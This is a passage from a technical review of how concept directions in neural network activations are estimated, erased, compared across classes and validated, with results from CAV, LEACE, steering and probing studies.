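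The results on applications are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on that choice of target. One application is TCAV, Kim and colleagues' test of whether a network uses a concept. It computes the fraction of images for which a small step along the CAV raises a class's score, so 0.5 means no influence. The bird networks have to use the defining part, so the TCAV score should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, it was as far from 0.5 as possible with the difference of means, but not with the classifiers' CAVs. In ResNet18 every method got a perfect result, apparently because that network spreads the concept over the whole image, so irrelevant regions add less noise.

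The other application is removing a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV for the timestamp, then tested it on skin pictures that all carried a timestamp:

| Accuracy with timestamps | No correction | Best of four classifier CAVs | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 28% | 37% | 69% |
| ResNet50 | 51% | 69% | 71% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 55% | 67% | 72% |
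| Vision Transformer | 67% | 72% | 73% |

The advantage of the difference of means is very large in VGG16 and modest elsewhere. On the brightened X-rays, logistic regression did slightly better than the difference of means in the Vision Transformer (62% against 61%), while lasso, a regression that favours sparse weights, reached only 39%. The choice of method hardly mattered for real plasters in the skin photographs. VGG16 improved from 75% to 79% with the difference of means and to 78% with the best classifiers, and the other three networks barely changed with any method. I think a classifier's CAV is unreliable for editing, though it doesn't always fail.

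When the researchers wrongly labelled more clean images as having the timestamp, the classifiers' directions also quickly became less accurate, while the difference of means stayed accurate. This makes sense because mislabelling images at random shortens the difference of means without changing its direction.

### Retention, leakage, purity and interference

A direction that classifies well may still leave much of the concept elsewhere in the activation. Naowarat and colleagues therefore score a subspace with four measures, all based on linear probes:

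- Retention is the accuracy of a probe for the concept inside the subspace.
- Leakage is the accuracy of such a probe on what remains after removing the subspace.
- Purity is the error rate for a second concept inside the subspace, so high is good.
- Interference is the error rate for the second concept on what remains, so low is good.

They fit the subspace on one set of data, train the probes on a second and test them on a third. Earlier work on erasure often used the same data for the subspace and the probe.

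They compared five estimators on two models. For the text model BERT they used short biographies, labelled with 2 genders and 28 professions. For the speech model HuBERT they used 39 phones (speech sounds) and the identity of the speaker. The table gives retention, then leakage, in percent:

| | Gender | Profession | Phone | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3 / 98.7 | 77.7 / 63.8 | 87.0 / 85.6 | 47.3 / 63.0 |
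| LDA | 99.3 / 99.0 | 76.0 / 63.0 | 82.5 / 86.0 | 48.8 / 63.6 |
| Centroid PCA | 99.2 / 58.2 | 72.2 / 29.8 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.1 / 54.3 |
| Covariance | 99.1 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 30.0 | 76.6 / 29.6 | 18.0 / 54.4 |
| LEACE | 99.3 / 58.6 | 76.0 / 30.0 | 82.6 / 29.6 | 48.9 / 54.4 |
| Probe on the whole space | 99.1 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 79.9 |
| Guessing the commonest value | 53.5 | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

The gender column quantifies the earlier point that a concept's subspace may not be unique. Each of the five subspaces retains essentially all the gender information a linear probe can extract, but a new probe still gets 98.7% after the logistic regression subspace is removed.

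The toy example shows why removing a filter can leave information about the concept behind. Removing the direction (1, −0.8) leaves the part of d that is perpendicular to it, so a new probe can still separate night from day with 83% accuracy. Removing d itself makes the night and day means equal, and the probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

In every column, LEACE is within 0.1 points of LDA on retention and of the covariance method on leakage. Both matches follow from its formula. Inside the LEACE subspace, a probe receives only the readings of the LDA filters. Outside it, the remaining activation carries the same linear information as after the covariance method, because both methods remove the span of the centred value means. Compared with the covariance method, LEACE retains more of the concept inside the subspace and changes the activations less, but it does not erase more.

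LEACE also erases concepts incompletely on new data. After erasure, a probe still identified the phone 29.6% of the time, compared with 7.8% for guessing. The guarantee covers only the sample used to compute the means, and new speakers have different means. For gender, probe accuracy was 58.6%, fairly close to the 53.5% expected from guessing, but it rose to 68.5% after other researchers fine-tuned BERT to classify professions.

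Speaker identity was the clearest failure. The researchers fitted the methods on 40 speakers and the probes on 40 others. No method retained more than 48.9%, compared with 79.9% in the whole space, and none brought leakage below 54%. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same speakers as the probes, leakage fell to chance, so the earlier subspace had been specific to the 40 speakers used to fit it. Fitting on 1,172 speakers helped somewhat, and a 40-dimensional subspace then retained 60.9% and leaked 39.7%. Reducing leakage to 3.7% required removing 700 of the 768 dimensions, which raised the phone error from 12.2% to 36.6%. A concept with an open-ended list of values, such as speaker identity, may have no small subspace that works for values outside the sample.

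Thorough erasure can also damage a related concept. When LEACE removed profession from BERT, the error rate for gender rose from 0.9% to 15.1%. This is probably because some professions in the biographies have far more women than others, so the profession means also differ along the gender direction. Removing the logistic regression subspace did not cause this damage, but it left much of the profession information in place. Removing gender with LEACE raised the profession error only from 25.3% to 26.5%, because this removes a single dimension.

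### How PCA compares with directions learned from labels

In a paper later titled *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole and colleagues compared PCA with several labelled methods in language models. Their method, the recursive feature machine (RFM), fits a nonlinear function that predicts the concept label from the activations. It then averages the outer product of the function's gradient with itself over all training examples. The resulting matrix redefines distances for the next round of fitting. After a few rounds, RFM uses the matrix's top eigenvector, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive, as the concept vector.

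For detection they used Zou and colleagues' PCA on random pairs. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged texts that have the concept with the share of such texts that the detector flags. They come from the best single layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| | PCA | Logistic regression | Linear regression | RFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (hallucinated answers) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
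| HaluEval, transferred to general text | 0.63 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| FAVA (hallucinations) | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| AgentHarm (harmful requests) | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| ToxicChat (toxic prompts) | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| TruthGen (untruthful answers) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

PCA scores below RFM in all six rows and below linear regression in five, with the largest gap on ToxicChat. In the row where the researchers learned directions on question answering and applied them to general text, PCA had a much higher F1 score than logistic regression, but their accuracies were much closer, at 80% and 71%. Logistic regression probably flagged too few texts, which is a fault of its threshold more than of its direction, so the F1 gap is weak evidence that the PCA direction is more widely shared.

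How much the methods differed at steering depended on the task. Beaglehole and colleagues asked models to restate a Python program, steered them with a vector for JavaScript, and had GPT-4o rate the output. RFM did best, and both kinds of regression beat PCA and the difference of means. PCA produced no valid translations. When the task was to translate sentences into Chinese, German or Spanish, all five methods scored about the same.

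These results conflict with those of Im and Li, who found that the difference of means did far better than a classifier's direction. Neither ranking is likely to hold generally, partly because choices other than the estimator matter so much. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) kept RFM and the training texts fixed and varied only the token whose activation they used. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 512 concepts, such as fears, moods and personas. Success ranged from 26.6% to 61.3% across four fixed tokens at the end of the prompt, and was 49.3% for the token that Beaglehole and colleagues had used. Choosing the token separately at each layer, by how strongly it attended to the words that introduced the concept, raised success to 78.2%. The other four estimators, including PCA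 and the difference of means, showed a similar pattern.

The labels can also be too crude. An instruction to act as someone afraid of snakes should affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than the answer to a question about the colour of the sky, but both prompts usually get the label 1. When Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced that label with the amount of attention to the instruction, steering with RFM succeeded for more than 90% of the concepts, and linear regression also improved.

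Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a larger detection test in *AXBENCH*, covering 500 concepts at each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models, with 144 labelled examples per concept. The test set included deliberately difficult negatives, such as texts that use a related word in another sense. The difference of means was among the best detection methods, and it beat sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features without concept labels, at both detection and steering.

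The PCA in that benchmark differs from the PCA in Beaglehole and colleagues' table. Wu and colleagues took the first component of the positive examples alone. All of those examples contain the concept, so the direction along which they vary most may have little to do with it. Wu and colleagues report that adding the negative examples made no significant difference. A low score for "PCA" in a benchmark therefore applies only to the version tested. None of these tests used class-centred PCA on data with several known classes.

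### Choosing an estimator

A classifier or LDA is the natural choice for reading a concept in the same kind of inputs that supplied the labels, since it optimises for high accuracy. Pahde and colleagues also recommend classifiers for this use, for example in models that first score an input on a list of concepts and then predict from the scores. The difference of means is often safer for reading the concept in a new class, because a filter may rely on noise correlations that the new class lacks. The difference of means also avoids estimating and inverting S, which is hard with few examples.

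The difference of means is also the best starting point for editing, because it estimates the shift that the concept causes. The JavaScript experiment is a reason to try a regression direction too and compare the outputs.

LEACE is the best for erasure of the five methods that Naowarat and colleagues tested. Anyone who uses it should train a new probe on new data afterwards, and that data should include new speakers or topics if the model will be used on them. An LDA or logistic regression direction is a poor choice for erasure, even when the classifier is very accurate.

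Describing how a network represents a concept, or comparing classes, requires the encoding direction, which is given by the difference of means for a concept with two values and by centroid PCA for a concept with more. A filter can be misleading even about which individual neurons respond to the concept. When Pahde and colleagues examined the neurons with the largest weights in their timestamp CAVs, those from the difference of means responded to timestamps, while several from the SVM's direction responded to unrelated features.

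## How can one test that a direction is really shared?

The best evidence that several classes share a direction is that the directions fitted separately in each class agree after a correction for noise, and that a direction fitted without a given class still works in that class. Steering can add to this evidence but can't replace it, because quite different vectors can change a model's output in much the same way.

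### Cosines between separately fitted directions

The simplest test is to fit a direction in each class and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) introduced a neuroscience version of this test, called the parallelism score, for recordings of 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys responded to four pictures by holding or releasing a button, and every 50 to 70 trials the correct responses reversed without warning. Four pictures under two sets of rules ("contexts") make eight conditions.

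To score a variable that splits the conditions into two groups of four, such as context, the researchers paired each condition pᵢ in one group with a condition qᵢ in the other and computed

vᵢ = (f(pᵢ) − f(qᵢ)) / |f(pᵢ) − f(qᵢ)|

where f is the mean activity in a condition. The parallelism score is the average cosine between these four vectors, for whichever pairing makes it highest:

PS = max over pairings of (1/6) Σ vᵢ · vⱼ, summed over the six pairs i < j

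With image classes the pairing is usually obvious (night cats with day cats, night cars with day cars), so there is no need to maximise over pairings. A test that does maximise should also do so in the baseline, because maximising raises the score of random data too.

An average cosine can also hide a class that does not share the direction. If cats and dogs share a direction and cars have a perpendicular one, the three pairwise cosines are 1, 0 and 0. Their average is the same as if all three were 0.33, so it is better to report the cosine for every pair.

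### Correcting the cosine for noise

Sampling noise makes directions look less alike than they are. Let u and v be the true differences of means in two classes, and let the estimates be u + e and v + f, where the errors e and f are independent and average zero. The dot product of the estimates then averages u · v, because every term containing an error averages zero. But the squared length of the first estimate averages |u|² + E, where E is the average of |e|², and that of the second averages |v|² + F. In many dimensions these quantities vary little around their averages, so

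observed cosine ≈ u · v / √((|u|² + E)(|v|² + F))

Now take two independent estimates of u, each with the same amount of noise. Their dot product averages |u|², so their cosine, the repeat agreement, is about

r(u) = |u|² / (|u|² + E)

and similarly for v. Substituting these gives

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r(u) · r(v))

We estimate the true cosine by dividing the observed cosine by the square root of the product of the two directions' repeat agreements. Charles Spearman published the equivalent correction for correlations in 1904. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) used the same approach to derive a formula for the repeat agreement of a difference of means, and simulations matched it to within 0.0015.

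Suppose the toy example has 800 dimensions, and we have 100 night and 100 day pictures of each class. The true difference has a squared length of 4² = 16. Each mean has an error variance of 1/100 on every axis, so E = 800 × 2/100 = 16. The repeat agreement is therefore 16/32 = 0.5 in every class, and the cat and car directions will have an observed cosine of about 0.5 even though they are identical. If the repeat agreement were 0.95 in both classes, the same observed cosine would imply a true cosine of 0.53, so the true directions would differ.

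Measuring repeat agreement by splitting one sample in half underestimates the agreement for the full sample, because each half has twice the error variance. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this by converting a split-half agreement r into 2r/(1 + r). In the example, halves of 50 pictures agree at 1/3, which becomes 0.5 after the correction.

Noise is sometimes smaller than this. Varshney computed the difference in means between 256 harmful and 256 harmless prompts in the language model Qwen2.5 1.5B. Directions from split halves had cosines of 0.978 to 0.994, depending on the layer. Compressing the weights to 4 bits gave a direction whose cosine with the original was 0.965, while directions from split halves within the compressed model had a cosine of 0.980, with a standard deviation of 0.005. So a cosine of 0.965 can indicate a real difference when noise is low, while a cosine of 0.5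 may not when noise is high. Varshney measured the noise inside the compressed model because compression can itself add noise. For the same reason, each class needs its own measure of agreement between repeated estimates.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two estimates are independent, which is false if the classes share examples. Many CAVs, for instance, are trained with the same random images as negatives for every concept. If the estimates of two perpendicular directions in the 800-dimensional example shared their 100 negatives, they would have a cosine of 0.25, and the correction would raise it to 0.5.

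Shared content can have a similar effect. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) compared sentiment directions from sentences in Hausa and Yoruba with directions from the same sentences after machine translation into English and back. In all fifteen comparisons, the observed cosine was higher than √(r(u) · r(v)), so the corrected cosine would be above 1.

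Bias is harder to notice, because a bias that recurs in every sample also raises the repeat agreement. At one layer of the model AfroLlama, Said and colleagues found a Yoruba sentiment direction with a split-half agreement of 0.943, but it also had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with the direction for sentence length.

The correction is also useless when repeat agreement is close to zero, because it divides by a tiny and uncertain number. Said and colleagues split their data by topic, so no topic appeared in both halves. At the final token, agreement in four models was 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba. In one model, the Yoruba figure ranged from −0.12 to 0.28, depending on the topics used.

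### Principal angles between subspaces

Comparing individual basis vectors can be misleading for concepts that need several dimensions, because the data may determine only the subspace, as Tang and colleagues proved for their linear model. If two classes share a plane but one basis is rotated by 45 degrees within that plane, matching basis vectors have a cosine of only 0.71.

Principal angles compare two subspaces and do not depend on the basis chosen for either. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle among vectors perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. If the columns of U and V are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of UᵀV. For example, the plane of axes 1 and 2 and the plane of axes 1 and 3 have cosines of 1 and 0, so they share exactly one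 direction.

The first principal angle between two subspaces is the best match out of many, so its cosine can be high by chance. For two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space, the largest cosine is about 2√((k/d)(1 − k/d)) when k is large but below d/2. In 4,096 dimensions that is 0.18 for k = 32 and 0.59 for k = 400. Sampling noise can also inflate measured similarity. *Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) found that the standard estimate of a related similarity measure is too high in small samples, even when the true similarity is zero.

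Even if the subspaces match exactly, the classes' directions within them may differ, so those need comparing too.

### Reading the concept in a held-out class

A linear classifier can detect a concept accurately in every class even if no two classes share a direction. In the earlier example, night-time has perpendicular directions v₁, v₂ and v₃ for cats, dogs and cars. A classifier trained on all three classes can use the sum of these directions. Each class then has a mean shift of ±2/√3 = ±1.15 along the classifier's direction, with noise of standard deviation 1, so the classifier labels 88% of new pictures correctly in every class. It labels only 50% correctly in a fourth class whose direction is perpendicular to the other three. Testing on new pictures of the original classes therefore can't reveal that the classes don't share a direction. The variance shares that Shao and colleagues used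 have the same weakness.

The solution is to hold out whole classes. Bernardi and colleagues call the result cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP). In their main analysis they trained a linear classifier on three conditions from each group of four, tested it on the remaining two conditions, and averaged over the 16 ways of choosing them. For a concept in C classes, the equivalent is

CCGP = (1/C) Σ (accuracy in class c of a classifier trained on the other C − 1 classes)

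Their results show how much the two kinds of test can differ. After a picture appeared, an ordinary classifier could read the context from one part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but CCGP was at chance. In another part, just before the picture appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 90% and CCGP was about 80%. CCGP was also 0.07 to 0.11 lower in all three brain areas when the monkeys made mistakes, while ordinary accuracy did not change significantly.

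The same pattern appeared in a small artificial network trained to classify handwritten digits from 1 to 8 as odd or even, and as above 4 or not. Eight digits can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. For every split, an ordinary classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly using the last hidden layer, but only the two trained splits had CCGP above chance.

Parallel directions usually help a classifier transfer. *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization* (2025) reports a strong correlation between parallelism and out-of-distribution accuracy in image models that had to name shapes. But CCGP can be low even if the directions are parallel, partly because the classifier keeps its old threshold. If the car centroid were 6 units further along the night-time axis, even daytime cars would average +4, and the classifier would call almost every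 car "night". Accuracy is therefore worth reporting both with the old threshold and after class-centring. Bernardi and colleagues mention that CCGP can also be low because the noise tilts the classifier or because the two values are closer together in the new conditions than in the training ones.

CCGP can also be high when the directions agree only moderately. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave Llama and Qwen models a text version of the monkeys' task, with nonsense words in place of the pictures. In sessions where the models adapted to a rule change after one error, CCGP for context across words was 0.85, but the parallelism score was only 0.50. These scores are compatible because a direction can classify well without being closely aligned with the right one. In the toy example, a direction with a cosine of 0.5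 to the right one still classifies 84% of pictures correctly, and it would do better with less noise. High accuracy in a held-out class therefore shows that the direction is useful there, but the corrected cosine is needed to measure how similar the directions are.

The result also depends on the number and choice of training classes. In the earlier example of overlapping directions, a classifier trained on cats gets 90% of cars right. One trained on cats and dogs gets 92%, and with very many such classes it would approach 94.5%, although the classes share no more than before. Similar classes should be held out together, because a classifier trained on cats may succeed on dogs and still fail on cars.

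### Choosing a baseline

Three baselines answer different questions.

Random directions drawn with the same covariance as the data show how similar two directions would be if they shared only the general shape of the activations. Suppose 10 of 4,096 axes have variance 400 and the rest have variance 1. Two random vectors drawn with this covariance have a typical cosine of about 0.16, ten times the 0.016 expected if all axes had equal variance.

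Shuffling the concept labels shows what the whole procedure produces when the labels carry no concept. We shuffle "night" and "day" within each class, refit the directions, and repeat every choice, including the choice of layer. If the original comparison used the best of 30 layers, each shuffle must also use its own best of 30. This baseline doesn't rule out sentence length as the explanation for a shared direction, because shuffling also breaks the link between label and length.

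Shuffling the class labels shows how similar the directions would look if the classes did not differ. After class-centring, we assign pictures to the classes at random but keep their night and day labels. The cosine between the resulting directions is roughly an upper limit for the real cosine. In the 800-dimensional example, both are about 0.5, so there is no sign that the real classes differ. If the three real directions were perpendicular, the shuffled cosine would be about 0.25 and the real one about 0.

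Shuffled concept labels are too weak a baseline for CCGP, because shuffling makes the concept unreadable even within a class. Bernardi and colleagues instead moved the mean of each condition to a random position, keeping the total variance of the means and the shape of the noise. The concept usually remains readable, but its directions no longer match across conditions. A CCGP score above this baseline is evidence that the direction is shared, not just that the concept is readable.

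### Steering a held-out class

The tests so far concern what someone can read from the activations. To test whether the network uses the direction, researchers fit it on examples from some classes, add it to the activations of another class, and see whether the output changes as expected.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, did this with colour. They estimated a vector for each of six colours from synthetic pictures of simple shapes. Then, for 60 real photographs, they removed the component of the activations along the true colour's vector and added the same amount along another colour's vector. With vectors computed from centroids, the three models output the new colour in 85%, 88% and 96% of cases. A vector that only disrupted colour should produce the chosen colour in at most about a fifth of cases, since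 there were five alternatives. Vectors from a classifier succeeded in only 4% of cases in two of the models and 61% in the third, which fits the earlier distinction between encoding and decoding directions.

Success on photographs shows that the vectors affect colour well beyond the drawings they came from, but not that photographs and drawings have the same colour directions. Suppose the night directions for cats and cars have a cosine of 0.64, and the network detects night in cars along the car direction. The cat vector then has 64% of the effect of a car vector of the same length, and making it 1.56 times as long gives the full effect. Researchers often try several strengths and report the best, which can hide this difference.

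### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, object more generally that we can't determine from a model's behaviour alone which vector represents a concept. For small changes, adding a vector v to the activations changes the model's output scores for the next token by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to the activations. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then under this approximation v plus any multiple of v₀ has the same effect as v.

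They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B on five traits, such as formality and sentiment. For each trait, they computed a difference of means from 50 pairs of prompts, added it at the middle layer, and used separate classifiers to score the trait in the output. Then they also added a random vector perpendicular to it. Across ten random vectors per trait, the average change in trait score was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible change.

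They also compared the difference of means with a principal component of the same data. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than 0.25 standard deviations. For sentiment in Llama, two vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave scores only 0.19 apart.

The theoretical point is sound, but the experiments support it less firmly than the paper suggests. The main test added unit vectors to a difference of means that was not scaled to unit length, so the sum may have been close to the original difference. Two vectors would also get similar scores if neither changed the trait much. In another test, on several kinds of prompt, the scores differed by up to about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which the researchers attribute to noisy classifiers.

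The outputs were not strictly the same either. When the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, it moved Qwen's next-token scores about as far as steering itself did (41 against 44 for formality, and 118 against 113 for truthfulness), so the later layers do not ignore these vectors. Geometry alone predicts a result the researchers stress, that the perpendicular vectors moved Qwen's scores only about 0.7 times as far as replacing the steering vector with a random one did. If all the vectors have length 1, adding a perpendicular vector moves the activation by 1, while swapping one vector for another perpendicular to it moves the activation by √2, and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

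The study shows that a trait score is a crude measure, and many different vectors can get the same score. Successful steering in a held-out class is therefore evidence that the vector overlaps with something the network uses there, but not that it is that class's own concept direction.

### Evidence that could restore the inference

The most direct remedy is to estimate the direction in the held-out class as well. Behaviour does not determine v₀, but the difference of means between night cars and day cars does, since it converges to a single value with enough data. If the cat and car vectors have a corrected cosine near 1, and both change the output for cars equally at the same strength, the evidence for a shared direction no longer comes from steering alone.

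Removing a direction is also a stricter test than adding one, because increasing the strength can't make up for a poor match. With a cosine of 0.64 between the cat and car directions, removing the cat direction from class-centred car activations eliminates only 0.64² = 41% of the night-time signal along the car direction. However, if the output hardly changes, that could also mean the network has a second copy of the concept elsewhere.

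Another check is whether the edited activations resemble real ones. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common edits push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but an edit can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that ordinary inputs never activate.

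Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models to test ways of detecting their use. On sentences about gender, the distance from an edited activation to its nearest natural neighbours did worse than chance at identifying successful edits that relied on a planted pathway. A better check was to rerun the model while keeping each later neuron within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the answer depended on activity outside that range, much of the model's preference for it disappeared. This check worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00, where 0.5 is chance. It was unreliable when only the combination of neuron activations was unusual, with an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

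In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons operating outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5 7B, the figure was about 30% for one grammatical task, but only when the search excluded directions the model normally uses. Hidden pathways therefore seem a greater danger for directions optimised to change the output than for a plain difference of means.

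## How fast does a direction estimated from labelled examples settle?

The angle between an estimated difference of means and the true one is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, so halving the angle takes about four times as much data. The error depends on the number of examples in each group, so if only 50 pictures show the concept, adding pictures without it does not reduce the error from those 50.

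### The error of a difference of means

The mean of n independent activations with covariance Σ has covariance Σ/n. When two means come from separate samples, their errors are independent, so the covariances add. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, give the result for CAVs: a difference of means from n₊ examples with the concept and n₋ without it has covariance Σ₊/n₊ + Σ₋/n₋. Adding up the variances along all the axes (the trace, written tr) gives the total variance

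V = tr(Σ₊)/n₊ + tr(Σ₋)/n₋

which is also the average squared length of the error. The same formula covers FastCAV, a quicker method that takes the vector from the mean of all the examples to the mean of the concept examples. That vector is just a shortened difference of means, so it has the same angle to the truth.

To get the angle, let d be the true difference. As in the noise correction for cosines, the squared length of the estimate is about |d|² + V in many dimensions. Its dot product with d is about |d|², so

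cos(estimate, truth) ≈ 1 / √(1 + V/|d|²)

The cosine between an estimated direction and the true direction is the square root of the repeat agreement, because repeat agreement is measured between two noisy estimates, whereas the true direction has no noise. If two estimates agree at 0.5, each therefore has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true direction.

Suppose the trace is 100 in both groups and the true difference has a squared length of 4:

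| Examples per group | V | Cosine with the truth | Angle | Repeat agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.30 | 72° | 0.09 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.71 | 45° | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 18° | 0.91 |
| 5,000 | 0.04 | 0.995 | 6° | 0.99 |

Solving the formula for the sample size, a cosine of 0.9 takes 213 examples per group, and 0.99 takes about 2,460.

The number of dimensions affects the formula only through the total variance, which is compared with the squared length of the difference. A wide layer is therefore no worse than a narrow one if the extra axes carry little variance. If every axis is equally noisy, the total variance (the trace) grows in proportion to the width, which is why 100 pictures per group gave a repeat agreement of only 0.5 in the 800-dimensional toy example.

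Applying the formula to real data requires an estimate of |d|², but the squared length of the estimated difference is too large by V on average. With 50 examples per group, it averages 8 instead of 4, and using 8 in the formula gives a cosine of 0.82 instead of 0.71. Subtracting V from the squared length before using it corrects this bias. The formula also slightly underestimates the cosine when much of the noise lies along d, because an error in that direction changes the vector's length but not its angle.

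An estimated direction can classify well before it has settled. In the 800-dimensional example, the estimate from 100 pictures per group is 45 degrees off but classifies 92% of new pictures correctly.

### Many random examples can't replace concept examples

People who compute CAVs usually have few concept examples and a nearly unlimited supply of random ones. Concepts in Broden, a widely used set of labelled images, have about 50 examples each on average. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2026) analysed this situation by keeping n concept examples fixed and drawing N new random examples for each vector.

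Their main theorem concerns logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. If β(N) is the resulting CAV and β(∞) its limit, then for large N

√N · (β(N) − β(∞)) is approximately normal, with mean zero and a fixed covariance

so the total variance falls as 1/N, and ten times as many random examples cut it to a tenth. The theorem assumes that the CAV has a limit and gives the rate at which it gets there. They derive similar results for the SVM and for the difference of means, where the variance is exactly tr(Σ₋)/N.

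It is less obvious what the CAV converges to. As N grows, the random examples outnumber the concept examples so heavily that the classifier labels almost every input "random". Its threshold keeps moving, but its weights settle. Rearranging the equations in the proof gives

β(∞) = (n/λ) · (x̄ − z̃)

where λ is the strength of the penalty, x̄ is the mean activation of the concept examples, and z̃ is a weighted mean of the random activations in which those further along the CAV count for more. So the limit is itself a kind of difference of means, and it depends on the concept examples only through their number and x̄. If x̄ is off because the 50 examples happen to be unusual, more random examples do nothing about it.

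Suppose the trace is 100 and the squared length is 4. With 50 concept examples and 50 random ones, the error formula gives a cosine of 0.71 between the estimated direction and the true direction. Increasing the random examples to 500 raises the cosine to 0.80, and an infinite number would raise it only to 0.82. Increasing both groups to 500 raises it to 0.95.

Repeating the procedure with the same concept examples can hide sampling error. If two runs share the same 50 concept examples but each draws 5,000 fresh random ones, their vectors have a cosine of 0.997 with each other but only 0.82 with the true direction. Measuring all of the sampling error requires redrawing the concept examples too.

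Wenkmann and Garreau tested the 1/N rate on four kinds of data:

- images, with concepts such as "striped" and "dotted" in ResNet-50 and other networks
- census records, with sex as the concept
- film reviews, with groups of adjectives as concepts in BERT and a small chat model
- images paired with text, in CLIP and LLaVA-1.5.

They varied N from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each value and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They report that the variance fell roughly as 1/N throughout. The curves they fitted suggest that this is truer of some estimators than of others. At the earlier of the two ResNet-50 layers they report, the fits were:

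| | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.035 |
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| SVM | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |

If variance fell exactly as 1/N, it would drop thirtyfold between the two columns. The difference of means comes fairly close, but the SVM's variance falls by less than half. The SVM's remaining variance may come from its training procedure, which adds noise by processing examples in a random order. It can't come from the fixed concept images, since they shift every vector in the same way. The difference of means is therefore the better choice for a stable vector, and Wenkmann and Garreau also recommend it, partly because it is far quicker to compute.

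They also varied the number of concept examples while keeping the procedure for the random ones the same. The vectors generally became more stable with more examples on all four kinds of data. If every example takes the same effort to obtain, the formula for V implies that the sizes of the two groups should be in the ratio of the square roots of their traces. For instance, if the random images are four times as variable as the concept images, there should be twice as many of them.

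### A settled vector can still give an unsettled score

The TCAV score is the fraction of images for which a small step along the CAV raises the class score. It can remain unstable even when the CAV has settled. An image counts towards the score if its sensitivity S, the dot product of the CAV with the gradient of the class score, is positive, and the size of S has no effect.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, model the sensitivity for one image as normally distributed around its true value μ with variance σ²/N, where N is now the effective number of examples behind the CAV. The vote is then positive with probability

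Φ(√N · μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If the concept has no effect on the class score, μ is zero and the vote is a coin flip for every N. More data shrinks the fluctuations around zero, but their sign stays random. If the effect is tiny but real, the vote does settle, only slowly. With μ/σ = 0.02, it is positive 58% of the time at N = 100 and 98% of the time at N = 10,000.

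Averaging over the images of a class may not help much, because all the votes use the same CAV and flip together if the images have similar gradients. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, had already seen this in a small network that classified bars as horizontal or vertical. The colour of the bars was irrelevant to the task, so its TCAV score should have been about 0.5. Instead, scores for irrelevant concepts tended to be close to 0 or 1, and they flipped between the two when the researchers resampled the examples. Colour also counted as important under the usual significance test in two of the three layers.

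Wenkmann and Garreau found that the variance of TCAV scores often fell at first and then levelled off, which they attribute to images with sensitivities close to zero. In their fits, the variance approached a level corresponding to a standard deviation of about 0.04 at the ResNet-50 layer in the table above, but 0.15 at one layer of BERT. At that BERT layer, a score of 0.5 could come out as 0.65 by chance.

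Schnoor and colleagues replace the hard vote with a smooth one, Φ(αS), where α sets how sharply the vote changes around zero. A very large α gives back ordinary TCAV. For a whole class they standardise each image's sensitivity and average

Φ(κ · S/τ)

over the images. Here τ is the standard deviation that S would have if one redrew the examples and recomputed the CAV, and κ controls the sharpness. An image whose sensitivity is only a tenth of τ then contributes 0.54 instead of a full vote.

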